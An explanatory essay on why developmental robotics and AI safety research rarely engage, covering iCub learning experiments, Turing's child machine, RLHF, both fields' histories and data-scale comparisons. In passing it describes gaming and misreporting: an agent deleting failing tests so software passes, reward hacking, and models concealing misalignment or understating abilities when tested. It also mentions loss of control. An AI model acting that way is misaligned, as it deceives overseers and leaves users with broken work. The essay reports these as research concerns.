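# Why developmental robotics and mainstream AI safety research have rarely engaged

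## What are developmental robotics and AI safety research?

Developmental robotics, or epigenetic robotics, is the study of robots that acquire skills cumulatively, as children do, by exploring and by interacting with people. AI safety research is the study of how to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI systems. Most of this research now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents. Its mainstream consists of the AI laboratories, the safety institutes and nonprofits, and the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post technical arguments about AI safety. Although the two fields study very different machines, researchers in both have to ask what a machine's training leads it to pursue.

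### Two learners

The iCub is a humanoid robot the size of a small child, with cameras for eyes and touch sensors in its hands. In *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics*, Law, Shaw and colleagues (2014) started one with no task and no data on how its joints and cameras relate to each other. Their software gave each new sight or sensation a high excitation value, which fell with time and repetition, and the robot turned to whichever stimulus had the highest value. It then moved at random, which roboticists call motor babbling, after the babbling of infants. When a movement seemed to affect the stimulus, the robot repeated it, and if the effect recurred, the software stored the link between the movement and the sensation.

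The experiment used 15 of the robot's 53 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), still too many to learn at once. So the researchers locked most of the joints and released them roughly in the order infants gain control of their bodies, from the eyes downwards. Each joint was released once skill at the earlier movements had passed a threshold. After twenty minutes, the robot was turning its eyes and head together toward things. After an hour it reached smoothly for objects its cameras detected, and after three and a half hours it put one object on top of another. Its hand landed within a centimetre of the target, which was accurate enough to grasp objects six to eight centimetres across. The first reaches took place in a simulator, where a flailing arm could do no damage, so the one-hour figure makes the robot's progress look slightly better than it was.

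*Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects* (Morse, Benitez and colleagues, 2015) describes how a person taught a made-up word, "modi", to another iCub. The experimenter put one object to the robot's left and another to its right, so that it had to turn its body to face each. Then, with both objects out of sight, the experimenter drew its attention to where one of them had been and said the word. When the two objects came back in a new position, the robot picked the correct one on 71% of tests, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Its program connected words and sights only through the robot's posture. If the robot sat down for the naming but stood for the rest of the session, it did no better than chance. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 16-month-old toddlers, and a change of posture disrupted their learning too.

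The second kind of learner, a language model, has no body. It starts as a large neural network with random settings. In pretraining, its developer trains it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. The resulting system can continue almost any passage, whether a recipe or a threat, but has no particular tendency to be useful. People then rate its answers, and further training, one of a group of methods called post-training, pushes it toward the kind they prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training.

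### What counts as success

*Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003), a survey from the field's early years, describes two aims: using robots to test theories of how children develop, and using knowledge of children to build better robots. The posture study achieved the first aim, since the robot yielded new predictions about toddlers that held up. The reaching study belongs more to the second. The robot had to learn, without supervision, to detect objects, reach for them, grasp them and move them about. An engineer could have calculated the arm's geometry beforehand and skipped the babbling, but then there would have been no development to study.

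AI safety researchers study whether a system will cause harm and how to prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts this work into four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in operation, and preparing society for failures. Much of this work has little to do with what a machine pursues. For example, when a criminal gets a model to help with a cyberattack, the problem is the criminal's aims.

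The part of the agenda closest to developmental robotics is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its overseers' intentions and they cannot correct it. Success is hard to observe because it consists of things not happening, and because the system may interfere with the measurement. Casper and Mindermann therefore list among their priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested, and so may understate its harmful abilities or conceal its misalignment.

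Behavior that developmental roboticists welcome can alarm AI safety researchers. The iCub robot pointed at objects beyond its reach and stacked others, though no one had assigned it either task, and the experimenters counted this as development. A safety evaluator who saw a software agent pursue a goal no one had given it would report it as a warning.

### Turing's child machine

Both fields can claim the British mathematician Alan Turing as an ancestor. Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation, and considered how to write a program good enough to play it. He estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might manage by hand if none of their work had to be thrown away. He preferred the faster method of writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

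Turing pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, in a faster version of evolution where the experimenter's judgement replaces natural selection. Teaching would rely partly on punishment signals, which make whatever came just before them less likely to recur, and reward signals, which make it more likely. Turing added that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings. He had taught a child machine of his own a few things, but said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

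He also saw that a teacher who can communicate only through rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number of them given. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing the text, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. The pupil therefore also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher can give orders. Present-day language models fit this account rather well. Most of their knowledge comes from text, and the ratings, which carry much less information, steer what the models have already learned from it.

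Developmental roboticists can point to the end of the paper, where Turing suggested giving a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teaching it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. This is very nearly what happened with "modi". But Turing also suggested the opposite approach, starting with something abstract such as chess, and thought people should try both. Nor was he much concerned about the machine's body, because he thought Helen Keller's education showed that a pupil can learn without sight as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. His comparison of a child's brain to a mostly blank notebook also now looks wrong, as Lungarella and colleagues cite many behavioural predispositions in infants as evidence that they are not blank slates.

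Two of Turing's other remarks are early versions of ideas in safety research. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, or some other criterion, and supposed that a very large number of solutions would do. He took this as a reason to search at random. But if many different internal mechanisms produce equally satisfactory behaviour, a teacher who cannot look inside the machine does not know which one it has learned. That worry is now close to the centre of safety research.

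### Rewards, drives and outside help

The reward function, a later form of Turing's two signals, is the rule that scores a learner's behaviour and so determines what it learns to do. A reward function for a robot arm might give one point whenever the hand touches a red block. Because the rule scores only contact, the arm gets the same point for reaching out neatly as for shaking the table until the block rolls into its hand.

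Engineers usually write a reward rule with a task in mind. Intrinsic motivation is a reward that the learner generates internally for novelty, surprise or growing competence, whether or not it completes an assigned task. One example is the excitation values in the experiment by Law and colleagues, which lead the robot to attend first to its own movements, because they are new, and then to objects as the movements become familiar. Other designs reward learning progress, the rate at which the learner's errors fall.

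An innate drive is a motivation that exists before learning starts, supplied by evolution in animals and by a designer in machines. Infants, for instance, show an early preference for human faces and speech, and Lungarella and colleagues observe that caregivers can use it to guide what the infant does. They also distinguish innate value from acquired value, which depends on experience. Much of the comparison between robots, children and language models concerns how much acquired value anyone can instil, and how reliably.

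Shaping is training by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. To teach a robot to lift a cup, a trainer first rewards it for moving its hand toward the cup, then only for touching the cup, and finally only for lifting it. The trainer does not help the robot with any of these attempts.

In scaffolding, a more able partner temporarily takes on part of a task. The idea goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky and his zone of proximal development, the gap between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve with guidance from an adult or abler peers. Two children who do equally well alone may reach very different levels with help, and Vygotsky thought the level reached with help mattered more for teaching. The term "scaffolding" comes from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* by Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), which describes a tutor helping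 a child build a wooden pyramid puzzle. *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists what such a tutor does, including getting the child interested, cutting the task down to manageable steps, marking where the attempt departs from the ideal solution, keeping frustration in check and demonstrating how to do the task.

Scaffolding also has to be temporary. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, treats this fading as part of the definition. If the support is permanent, the learner and the support do the task together, which Pea calls distributed intelligence. The iCub's locked joints come close to scaffolding by this test. The locks limited what the robot could do and came off as its skill grew, although a program released them and no partner was watching.

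AI engineers use "scaffold" differently, to mean the software that connects a language model to the outside world and organises its reasoning and planning. An example is the loop of code that lets a model open a file, run a program and read the error message. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term this way, and argues, on evidence it calls preliminary, that a bare model's answers to questions are a poor guide to how the same model behaves inside a scaffold. This software is not meant as temporary help. Without it the model can no longer access the file, so in Pea's terms it is distributed intelligence. The older sense of "scaffold" is the one that matters for comparing machines with children.

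### Alignment and human feedback

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, within broader human values. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent to make some software pass its tests, and the agent might delete the tests that fail. The software would then pass all its remaining tests, but the programmer would be worse off. The red block example involved the same problem, though the harm there was a shaken table.

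Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of attempting alignment. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function to many of these choices, then train the model toward answers that the function scores highly. This method is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. But the function captures what people approve of as they read, and if they tend to approve of agreement, the model learns to agree. Casper and Mindermann call for better methods to prevent and measure sycophancy, in which a model affirms and reinforces a user's harmful beliefs.

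A roboticist who chooses an innate drive and a developer who chooses what raters should reward are both deciding what a learner will come to want, if "want" means only what its training disposes it to seek. Both then have to find out whether it worked. Yet researchers in the two fields seldom cite each other. The Singapore statement's policy priorities mention children as people to protect from AI-generated abuse images, not as learners whose motives others have had some success in forming. Lungarella and colleagues recommend robots as research tools partly because an experimenter can build a disorder into one and watch it develop with "no ethical issues involved", by which they meant issues about what people may do to robots.

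## How did each community form, and how separate are they?

Both communities began to organise in 2000. In April, researchers who studied robots, children, animals and language met at Michigan State University to discuss how minds develop. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Michigan researchers went on to build a fairly ordinary academic field, while the people around MIRI relied for years on websites and donors before universities, companies and governments joined them.

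### Developmental robotics

Michigan State University held the invitation-only *Workshop on Development and Learning* on 5–7 April 2000. The US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it. The organisers asked how an individual animal or machine expands its abilities by interacting with its environment. The four chairs were the computer scientist Juyang Weng and specialists in cognitive science, media technology and speech. In January 2001 the chairs and three colleagues set out a research programme called "autonomous mental development" in the journal *Science*.

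A separate series started in Europe that September, when the first International Workshop on Epigenetic Robotics (EpiRob) met in Lund, Sweden. The Communications Research Laboratory, a Japanese government institute, sponsored it. The introduction by Zlatev and Balkenius (2001) already covered both of the field's aims and called the existing psychological theories "somewhat speculative". *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Epigenetic Robotics* (Balkenius, Zlatev and colleagues, 2004) includes one paper on lessons from animal cognition and another on shaping a robot's behaviour through demonstrations.

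The Michigan workshop grew into the International Conference on Development and Learning (ICDL), which met at MIT in June 2002. Sources number the early meetings differently because some count the workshop as the first conference. EpiRob met in Edinburgh, Boston and Genoa, according to CareBots Project's *International Workshop on Epigenetic Robotics*. The two series covered much the same topics, and they merged in 2011. They held their first joint meeting in Frankfurt that August, and the IEEE AMD Technical Committee, which was responsible for the field within the engineers' association IEEE, called it "extremely successful". The conference was known as ICDL-EpiRob for some years, but it had returned to the name ICDL by the time Cruz (2020), in *CFP*, invited papers for a meeting in Chile.

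Weng was the first chair of that committee, which IEEE set up in 2004. The field got its own journal, *IEEE Transactions on Autonomous Mental Development*, in May 2009. In *Autonomous Mental Development*, the journal's first editor, Zhang (2009), welcomed work from computer science, neuroscience, psychology, medicine and philosophy, and asked authors to write for readers outside their specialty, since nobody could be an expert in all of these subjects. He expected the research to lead to drugs, neural implants and "truly intelligent machines", and he mentioned no risks. He also counted motivation among the capacities a machine would develop through experience, so from the start the journal's scope included what would motivate such a machine.

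The journal took its present name, *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems*, with the March 2016 issue. IEEE CIS's *Call for Nominations / Applications for the position of the Editor-in-Chief* (2015) explained the change as a way to broaden the scope while keeping the original core. The new scope included cognitive robotics, artificial life and developmental psychology, with no mention of safety or ethics.

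A shared robot also helped to hold the field together. The European Commission funded the RobotCub project, which built the iCub and published its design so other laboratories could use the same machine. Giorgio Metta and Giulio Sandini, who led the work in Genoa, were also co-authors of the 2003 survey by Lungarella and colleagues. Angelo Cangelosi, whose group in Plymouth used the iCub for the "modi" experiment, co-chaired the Frankfurt conference. In Osaka, Minoru Asada had directed a large project on the development of intelligence since 2005, funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer began at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris and then moved to Inria, the French national computing institute, where his team became known for its work on artificial curiosity. He had funding from the European Research Council.

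Sony supported Oudeyer early on, and the journal's first editor worked at Microsoft. But most of the field's main projects depended on public research agencies, and the people working on them were mostly professors, their students and researchers at national institutes.

### AI safety research

MIRI's founders originally wanted to bring about advanced AI sooner. Yudkowsky soon came to think that a machine far more intelligent than people would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to give it suitable goals, and the institute turned to that problem, funded by donations. In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning became the basis of LessWrong, a discussion website where AI risk was one of the main subjects. The Alignment Forum, a more technical site run by the same team, followed in 2018.

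*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Yudkowsky and to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that research on controlling superintelligent machines had to come before the machines. The paper also stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its members concluded that preventing human extinction was among the best options. The field's largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, came out of this movement and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It spends mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

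In June 2016, three months after the roboticists' journal changed its name, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wanted to turn worries about future machines into problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on, and their running example was a robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (a negative side effect), or cover a mess so it no longer sees it (reward hacking). Its owner can't check every decision it makes about what counts as rubbish, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping techniques but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and behavior it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

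A developmental roboticist would have recognised at least one of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", that of exploring safely. The researchers who trained the iCub to reach had dealt with a version of it by letting the robot try out movements in a simulator first. But the paper's cleaning robot was imaginary, and the people who took up its agenda mostly worked with simulated agents and, a few years later, with language models.

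Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three scholarly databases for work published from 1985 to 2019 and found a significant increase in publications from 2015 onwards. They searched under eleven headings, including privacy, fairness and explainable AI, so most of the growth they measured had little to do with MIRI's concerns. Interest in reward hacking and in machines that accept interruption was just emerging, and they thought the numbers might be so low partly because some organisations had decided not to publish. MIRI had by then decided to withhold most of its research for security reasons.

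The centre of the field then moved to the AI companies. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams by the late 2010s, and in 2021 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had co-written the 2016 paper, were among a group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic. These teams could study the most capable models directly, which outsiders generally couldn't, but they depended on their employers' priorities. OpenAI announced a large "superalignment" team in July 2023 and dissolved it less than a year later.

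Governments were the last to get involved. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon did the same. Both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025, when the British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MIRI has largely turned from technical research to warning the public. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

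### A measurement of a neighbouring divide

The nearest published measurement covers a different pair of fields, AI safety and AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conference venues from 2020 to 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to judge whether each match belonged to either field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety terms, pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed otherwise. They classified authors the same way, based on all their papers together.

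They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. Their main statistic is homophily, the share of links that join people from the same group, which was 83.1% overall. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% went to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. If members of two roughly equal groups chose co-authors at random, overall homophily would be about 50%.

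The overall figure needs some care because 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. The two separate percentages imply that for every link between safety and ethics, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. That puts 4.9 of every 5.9 links within a group, or 83%. This matches the published total exactly, so the calculation had no third category for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller must either have dropped them or assigned each of them to a side. Their result holds for specialists, but it is a poor guide to the half of the network whose work touched both subjects.

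Other results point the same way more weakly. A chain of at most five co-author links connects a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest paths between them, but the same 1% sit on 53% when the labels are shuffled. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few people in AI research having very many co-authors, and would exist without any divide.

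The study can't show how far apart AI safety and developmental robotics are. None of its twelve venues is a robotics conference, so it would miss a researcher who published only at ICDL. It also excludes preprints, journals and forum posts. Because it measures co-authorship, it can't detect when a safety researcher takes an idea from a developmental psychologist without writing a paper with one.

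Specialists in AI safety and AI ethics mostly write papers with others in their own field, even though the two groups attend many of the same conferences, study many of the same models and use the word "alignment". Developmental roboticists and safety researchers have fewer occasions to meet, so it would be surprising if they collaborated more than safety and ethics researchers do.

### Looking for each field in the other's work

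A small check of conference titles gives more direct evidence. ICDL's *Conference Program* (2025) for its Prague meeting lists 5 keynotes, 37 talks and 117 posters, excluding workshops. None of these 159 titles contains the word "safety", one uses "alignment" in the sense AI researchers use, and three mention large language models. The closest to a safety topic are a poster on caregiving robots that guess people's intentions in order to avoid dangerous situations, and another on measuring trust between humans and robots. Titles are a crude test, since a paper on curiosity might discuss its dangers in the text.

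The one exception was a poster by Marc Pickett and colleagues, *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (2024). It is about how a designer can build in a fixed response to a trigger without knowing how the trigger will look to the learner. In the formal version, the learner receives a stream of observations, such as images, each of which stands for a letter. The designer knows the alphabet but not which images stand for which letters. The learner should respond whenever the letters spell a particular word, and otherwise do nothing. Infants' preference for faces is a similar case, because it had to evolve without information about what any particular infant would see. So the poster's "alignment" is close to what developmental roboticists call an innate drive, and the poster would have suited ICDL under either term.

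Another Prague poster, on guiding robots that choose their own goals, came close to the subject of alignment without using the word, though at least one robotics paper on such robots has since used "alignment" in its title. Researchers interested in these robots also have a workshop series outside the main conference, on intrinsically motivated open-ended learning. *Call for Participation* (Catenacci, 2025) announced the series' seventh meeting, in Hatfield, England, for the week before the Prague conference, and invited people from AI, robotics, psychology and biology.

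ICDL invites papers on ethics. The 2020 conference listed "ethics and trust in computational intelligence and robotics" among its topics. For the September 2026 meeting in Kyoto, ICDL asked for papers on "ethics in modeling learning and development", along with curiosity, play, emotional development and about a dozen other subjects. Neither list included AI safety or alignment, so a safety researcher could have submitted a paper under one of the ethics headings but would have had to guess whether it was welcome.

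The evidence in the other direction is thinner. None of the 58 references in Roytburg and Miller's paper is to developmental robotics, though a paper about safety and ethics had no particular reason to cite that field. Their choice of venues is stronger evidence, because in 2025 they could look for the conferences most central to current research on AI, language, safety and ethics without considering a robotics meeting.

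The two communities have not always been completely separate. According to dblp's *International Conference on Development and Learning (ICDL)*, the conference met in Monterey, California, in 2008, and its programme included an early paper on training a machine from human feedback.

### What kept them apart

The two fields grew at different times. Developmental roboticists had conferences by 2002 and a journal by 2009, when few academics worked on AI safety and most discussion of it took place on websites. When safety research expanded after 2015, machine learning was already the obvious field to work with. The new safety researchers went to machine-learning conferences because the systems they worried about were presented there, and they could easily overlook a conference about infants and robots.

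Funding encouraged the same pattern. A public grant to build a child-sized robot, or to study how toddlers acquire words, pays for that specific work, and the applicant has to persuade reviewers from robotics or psychology. A philanthropist who wants to prevent a catastrophe will look for different projects. Open Philanthropy, for example, paid for computing for *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), according to its acknowledgements. But some alignment research also receives public money. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) had support from the Flemish government, the European Research Council and the US National Science Foundation, as well as free use of a model from OpenAI. The research council and the foundation had also funded developmental robotics, so public funding alone did not keep anyone out of alignment research.

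Training has probably mattered more, because it determines what young researchers read and whom they meet. Developmental roboticists usually learn their subject through a doctorate in a laboratory that has a robot and, often, psychologists nearby. The European Commission funded a doctoral network in the field, called RobotDoC. Many alignment researchers enter through short programmes that the community runs itself. The work on unreflective alignment came out of one of these, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a complete reading course, the AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum. Someone who takes such a programme can be doing research within a few months, which helps the field grow quickly, but they learn mainly what its existing members consider relevant.

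The two communities also publish in different places. A post on the Alignment Forum can appear the day it is finished and attract expert comments within hours. A journal article may take a year to appear, but libraries index it, and it counts when its author applies for a university job. Alignment papers cite both kinds of source. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), for instance, cites LessWrong posts and Anthropic's alignment blog as well as conventional papers. A roboticist who searches the IEEE's database will find two decades of ICDL papers but none of those posts. Juric and colleagues warned in 2020 that holding so much discussion in blogs and comment threads made ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented.

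Outside checks could bring in people from other fields, but they seem to be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and one person coded all the papers, but Navaie calculates that the true share of papers citing such a check is unlikely to be above 28%.

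Geography is the weakest of the usual explanations. AI safety is concentrated around San Francisco and London, while developmental robotics has long had strong groups in Japan, Italy and France. Only one of the six ICDL meetings from 2021 to 2026 was in the United States, in Austin. Yet ICDL met in London in 2022, near Google DeepMind, and before that the field had often met in the United States, starting with the workshop in Michigan. Distance may explain why researchers from the two fields didn't meet by chance, but it didn't prevent them from reading each other's papers.

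It is harder to know whether these institutions caused the separation or followed from it. People who care about different questions will naturally set up different conferences and seek different funders. Roytburg and Miller argue that the barriers between safety and ethics are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two subjects overlap so much. That argument is less convincing for developmental robotics. Most of the titles in the Prague programme concern how infants or robots move, perceive, communicate and learn, and a safety researcher who worked on language models could reasonably have read it and decided not to attend.

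## What does each field assume about bodies, scale and autonomy?

Safety researchers who ignore developmental robotics probably assume that a machine's body has little to do with how dangerous it is, while developmental roboticists who ignore safety research may assume that software without a body will never understand enough to be dangerous. The two fields also disagree about how much experience a learner needs and whether a machine should choose its own goals.

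### The argument for a body

Developmental robotics began partly as a reaction against the idea that thinking means manipulating symbols. *A Schema-Based Robot Controller Complying With the Constraints of Biological Systems* traces the field to philosophers who held that thinking happens through the interaction of mind, body and environment, to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built robots from simple links between sensing and moving, and to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought children construct their knowledge by acting on things.

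In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the best-known objection to the symbolic view, the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. They can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and go on forever without learning what any of them means. To learn that, they need to connect some words to something other than words. Developmental roboticists propose connecting them to what the learner senses and does.

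Giulio Sandini, one of the leaders of the iCub project, takes this position with Sciutti and Morasso in *Artificial cognition vs. artificial intelligence for next-generation autonomous robotic agents* (2024). They write that present-day AI treats a chair as a three-dimensional shape, whereas the robots they want would treat it as something to sit on. On this view the concept depends on the body, since a low wall is a seat for an adult and an obstacle for a toddler. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites robotics research in which changing a robot's physical form significantly changed what it could perceive.

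*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to language. To act on "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile", a listener has to know where the cup is, whether it is within reach, how to grip it, and how the speaker will feel if it breaks. People learn most of this by moving about and handling things, and attach words to it later. Pezzulo and colleagues complain that most robots built on language models learn in the opposite order, starting with text.

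They also argue that abstract thought reuses the brain's systems for navigation. As a rat explores an enclosure, "grid cells" in its brain fire at regularly spaced locations, which gives it a kind of coordinate system. Some of the same cells respond when a rat has to hold down a lever until a changing tone reaches the right pitch. In another experiment, people learned how competent and how popular fictional characters were, and then made judgements about them. Brain scans showed a grid-like pattern, as if they were moving across a map with competence on one axis and popularity on the other.

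These results are good evidence about how animals think, but they don't show that every thinker has to work this way. Pezzulo and colleagues also report a finding that complicates the developmental story: grid cells can be active before an animal has any experience of navigation. Evolution therefore seems to have supplied much of the map, which movement then calibrates.

A similar argument applies to motives. An animal has to keep its temperature and energy within limits, so some events are good or bad for it before it has learned anything. The engineer Ali Minai thinks any generally intelligent machine will need something comparable. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) traces agency to drives such as curiosity and self-preservation, and describes language models as passive because they have none.

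The strongest version of the embodiment argument is that software alone can never be intelligent. Sandini and colleagues argue this because they think intelligence arises from an interaction between brain, body and environment, which is partly physical, so no program can reproduce it. A weaker version is that people happen to acquire concepts through their bodies, and that this is a good way for machines to acquire them too. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds good support for the role of the body in cognitive science and developmental psychology, but rates it as more contested than the need to ground symbols.

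### The agent without a body

Safety researchers inherited a much thinner picture of an agent from decision theory. The agent has beliefs, which give the probability P of each outcome o if it takes an action a, and goals, which give each outcome a utility U. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

If a delivery agent values a delivered parcel at 10 and a lost one at 0, it will prefer a route with a 90% chance of delivery (an expected value of 9) to one with an 80% chance (an expected value of 8). The expected-value formula has no term for a body and applies equally well to a robot, a chatbot or a company.

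It also separates beliefs from goals. An engineer could make the agent far better at achieving its goals by improving its estimates of P, without changing U. This is the intuition behind the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If so, a machine won't become kind simply by becoming more intelligent, and somebody has to give it suitable goals. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely any of them is or what a particular kind of training will produce.

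Someone who accepts the embodiment argument may object that no real animal's goals are separate from how it perceives and learns. Hunger affects what a fox notices, and therefore what it learns about its surroundings. Minai similarly says that an agent's values have to be present in its perception, its drives and its understanding of the world. This is a fair criticism of the formula as a description of learners, but it does little to weaken the orthogonality thesis, because a tiger and an octopus are both clever in pursuit of very different things. Minai even expects machines with unfamiliar bodies to have values that people may find incomprehensible. So the embodiment argument gives a safety researcher an extra reason to worry, unless designers can also supply the innate drives that make children teachable.

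Safety researchers have their own complaint about the formula, under the confusingly similar name of "embedded agency". Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI set out the problem in 2018. In the standard picture, an agent is like someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and sees images but is never inside the game. An extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which considers every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI needs unlimited computation, so it can't appear in any of the environments it considers. It might drop an anvil on its own hardware without foreseeing that this would end its calculations.

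A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. It has to predict events that depend on its own decisions. It may also have to decide whether to trust a more capable successor that it is building, or cope with a part of itself that pursues a different goal. An agent can face these problems without a robot's body. A language model on a rack of servers is embedded, since anyone with access can copy it, alter it or switch it off, but it isn't embodied in the roboticists' sense. The iCub robot is both embedded and embodied, though the software that learned where its hand was had no representation of its own off switch.

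The two ideas overlap on one question, which is where the agent stops and the world starts. Pezzulo and colleagues begin to answer it by describing brain circuits that distinguish sensations an animal causes itself from those the world causes. Roboticists have to solve this problem in practice, while embedded agency researchers have mostly treated it as a problem in logic.

Each picture leaves out something the other field studies. Because the formula takes U as given, a researcher who relies on it can work for years without asking how a learner acquires goals. The formula also doesn't describe the physical situation. The roboticist George Pappas points out in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that pouring hot water is fine if it goes into a mug but not if it goes onto someone's hand, so a robot can't judge the request from its wording. Developmental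 roboticists see that sort of problem every day. But they have had little reason to ask how a far more capable machine with the same motives would behave, because their own robots have been too limited to deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

### How much a learner needs to hear

In his profile at The Conversation, Mark Lee, a roboticist who worked on the iCub reaching experiment, contrasts developmental robotics with the "Big Data and Deep Learning methods" of modern AI.

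Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which its developer placed three to six months behind the best closed models, was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. That is about 25 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word, the rate used in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026). A child who heard a million words a month would need about two million years to hear that many.

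| Child's age | Words heard | Words in the model's training for each word the child hears |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30–40 million (upper limit) | 630,000–850,000 |
| 13 | about 100 million (range 50–200 million) | about 250,000 (range 130,000–510,000) |
| College age | about 350 million | about 73,000 |

The figure for thirteen-year-olds is also from *Reading Without a Reader*, and the one for college students is from *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), which warns that such comparisons may mislead. Children hear words among objects, faces and gestures, while the model gets only the text. The model's text also includes programming code and many languages, so 1.3 is only a rough conversion. The model also ends up with a wider range of knowledge than any thirteen-year-old has, including tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese.

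A fairer test trains a model on about as much language as a child hears. Frank trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of adults' speech to children. He compared their progress with parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his statistical model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, each word the child hears counts as much as the one before, and the odds double when the child's age doubles. Frank's estimates for the children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

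A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, whereas a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. The language models showed no such change, and their κ stayed close to 1. Frank's method can't establish why children speed up, and parents' reports partly measure how talkative a child has become. He suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve, and that they use the language they already know to work out new words. He leaves open whether richer interaction with caregivers also contributes.

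*Baby Scale* (2026) offers the embodiment argument some indirect support. As the amount of data grew, language models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text. One would expect this pattern if children learn grammar largely from speech and get much of the meaning from what they see and do, but also if parents leave a lot unsaid when talking to toddlers.

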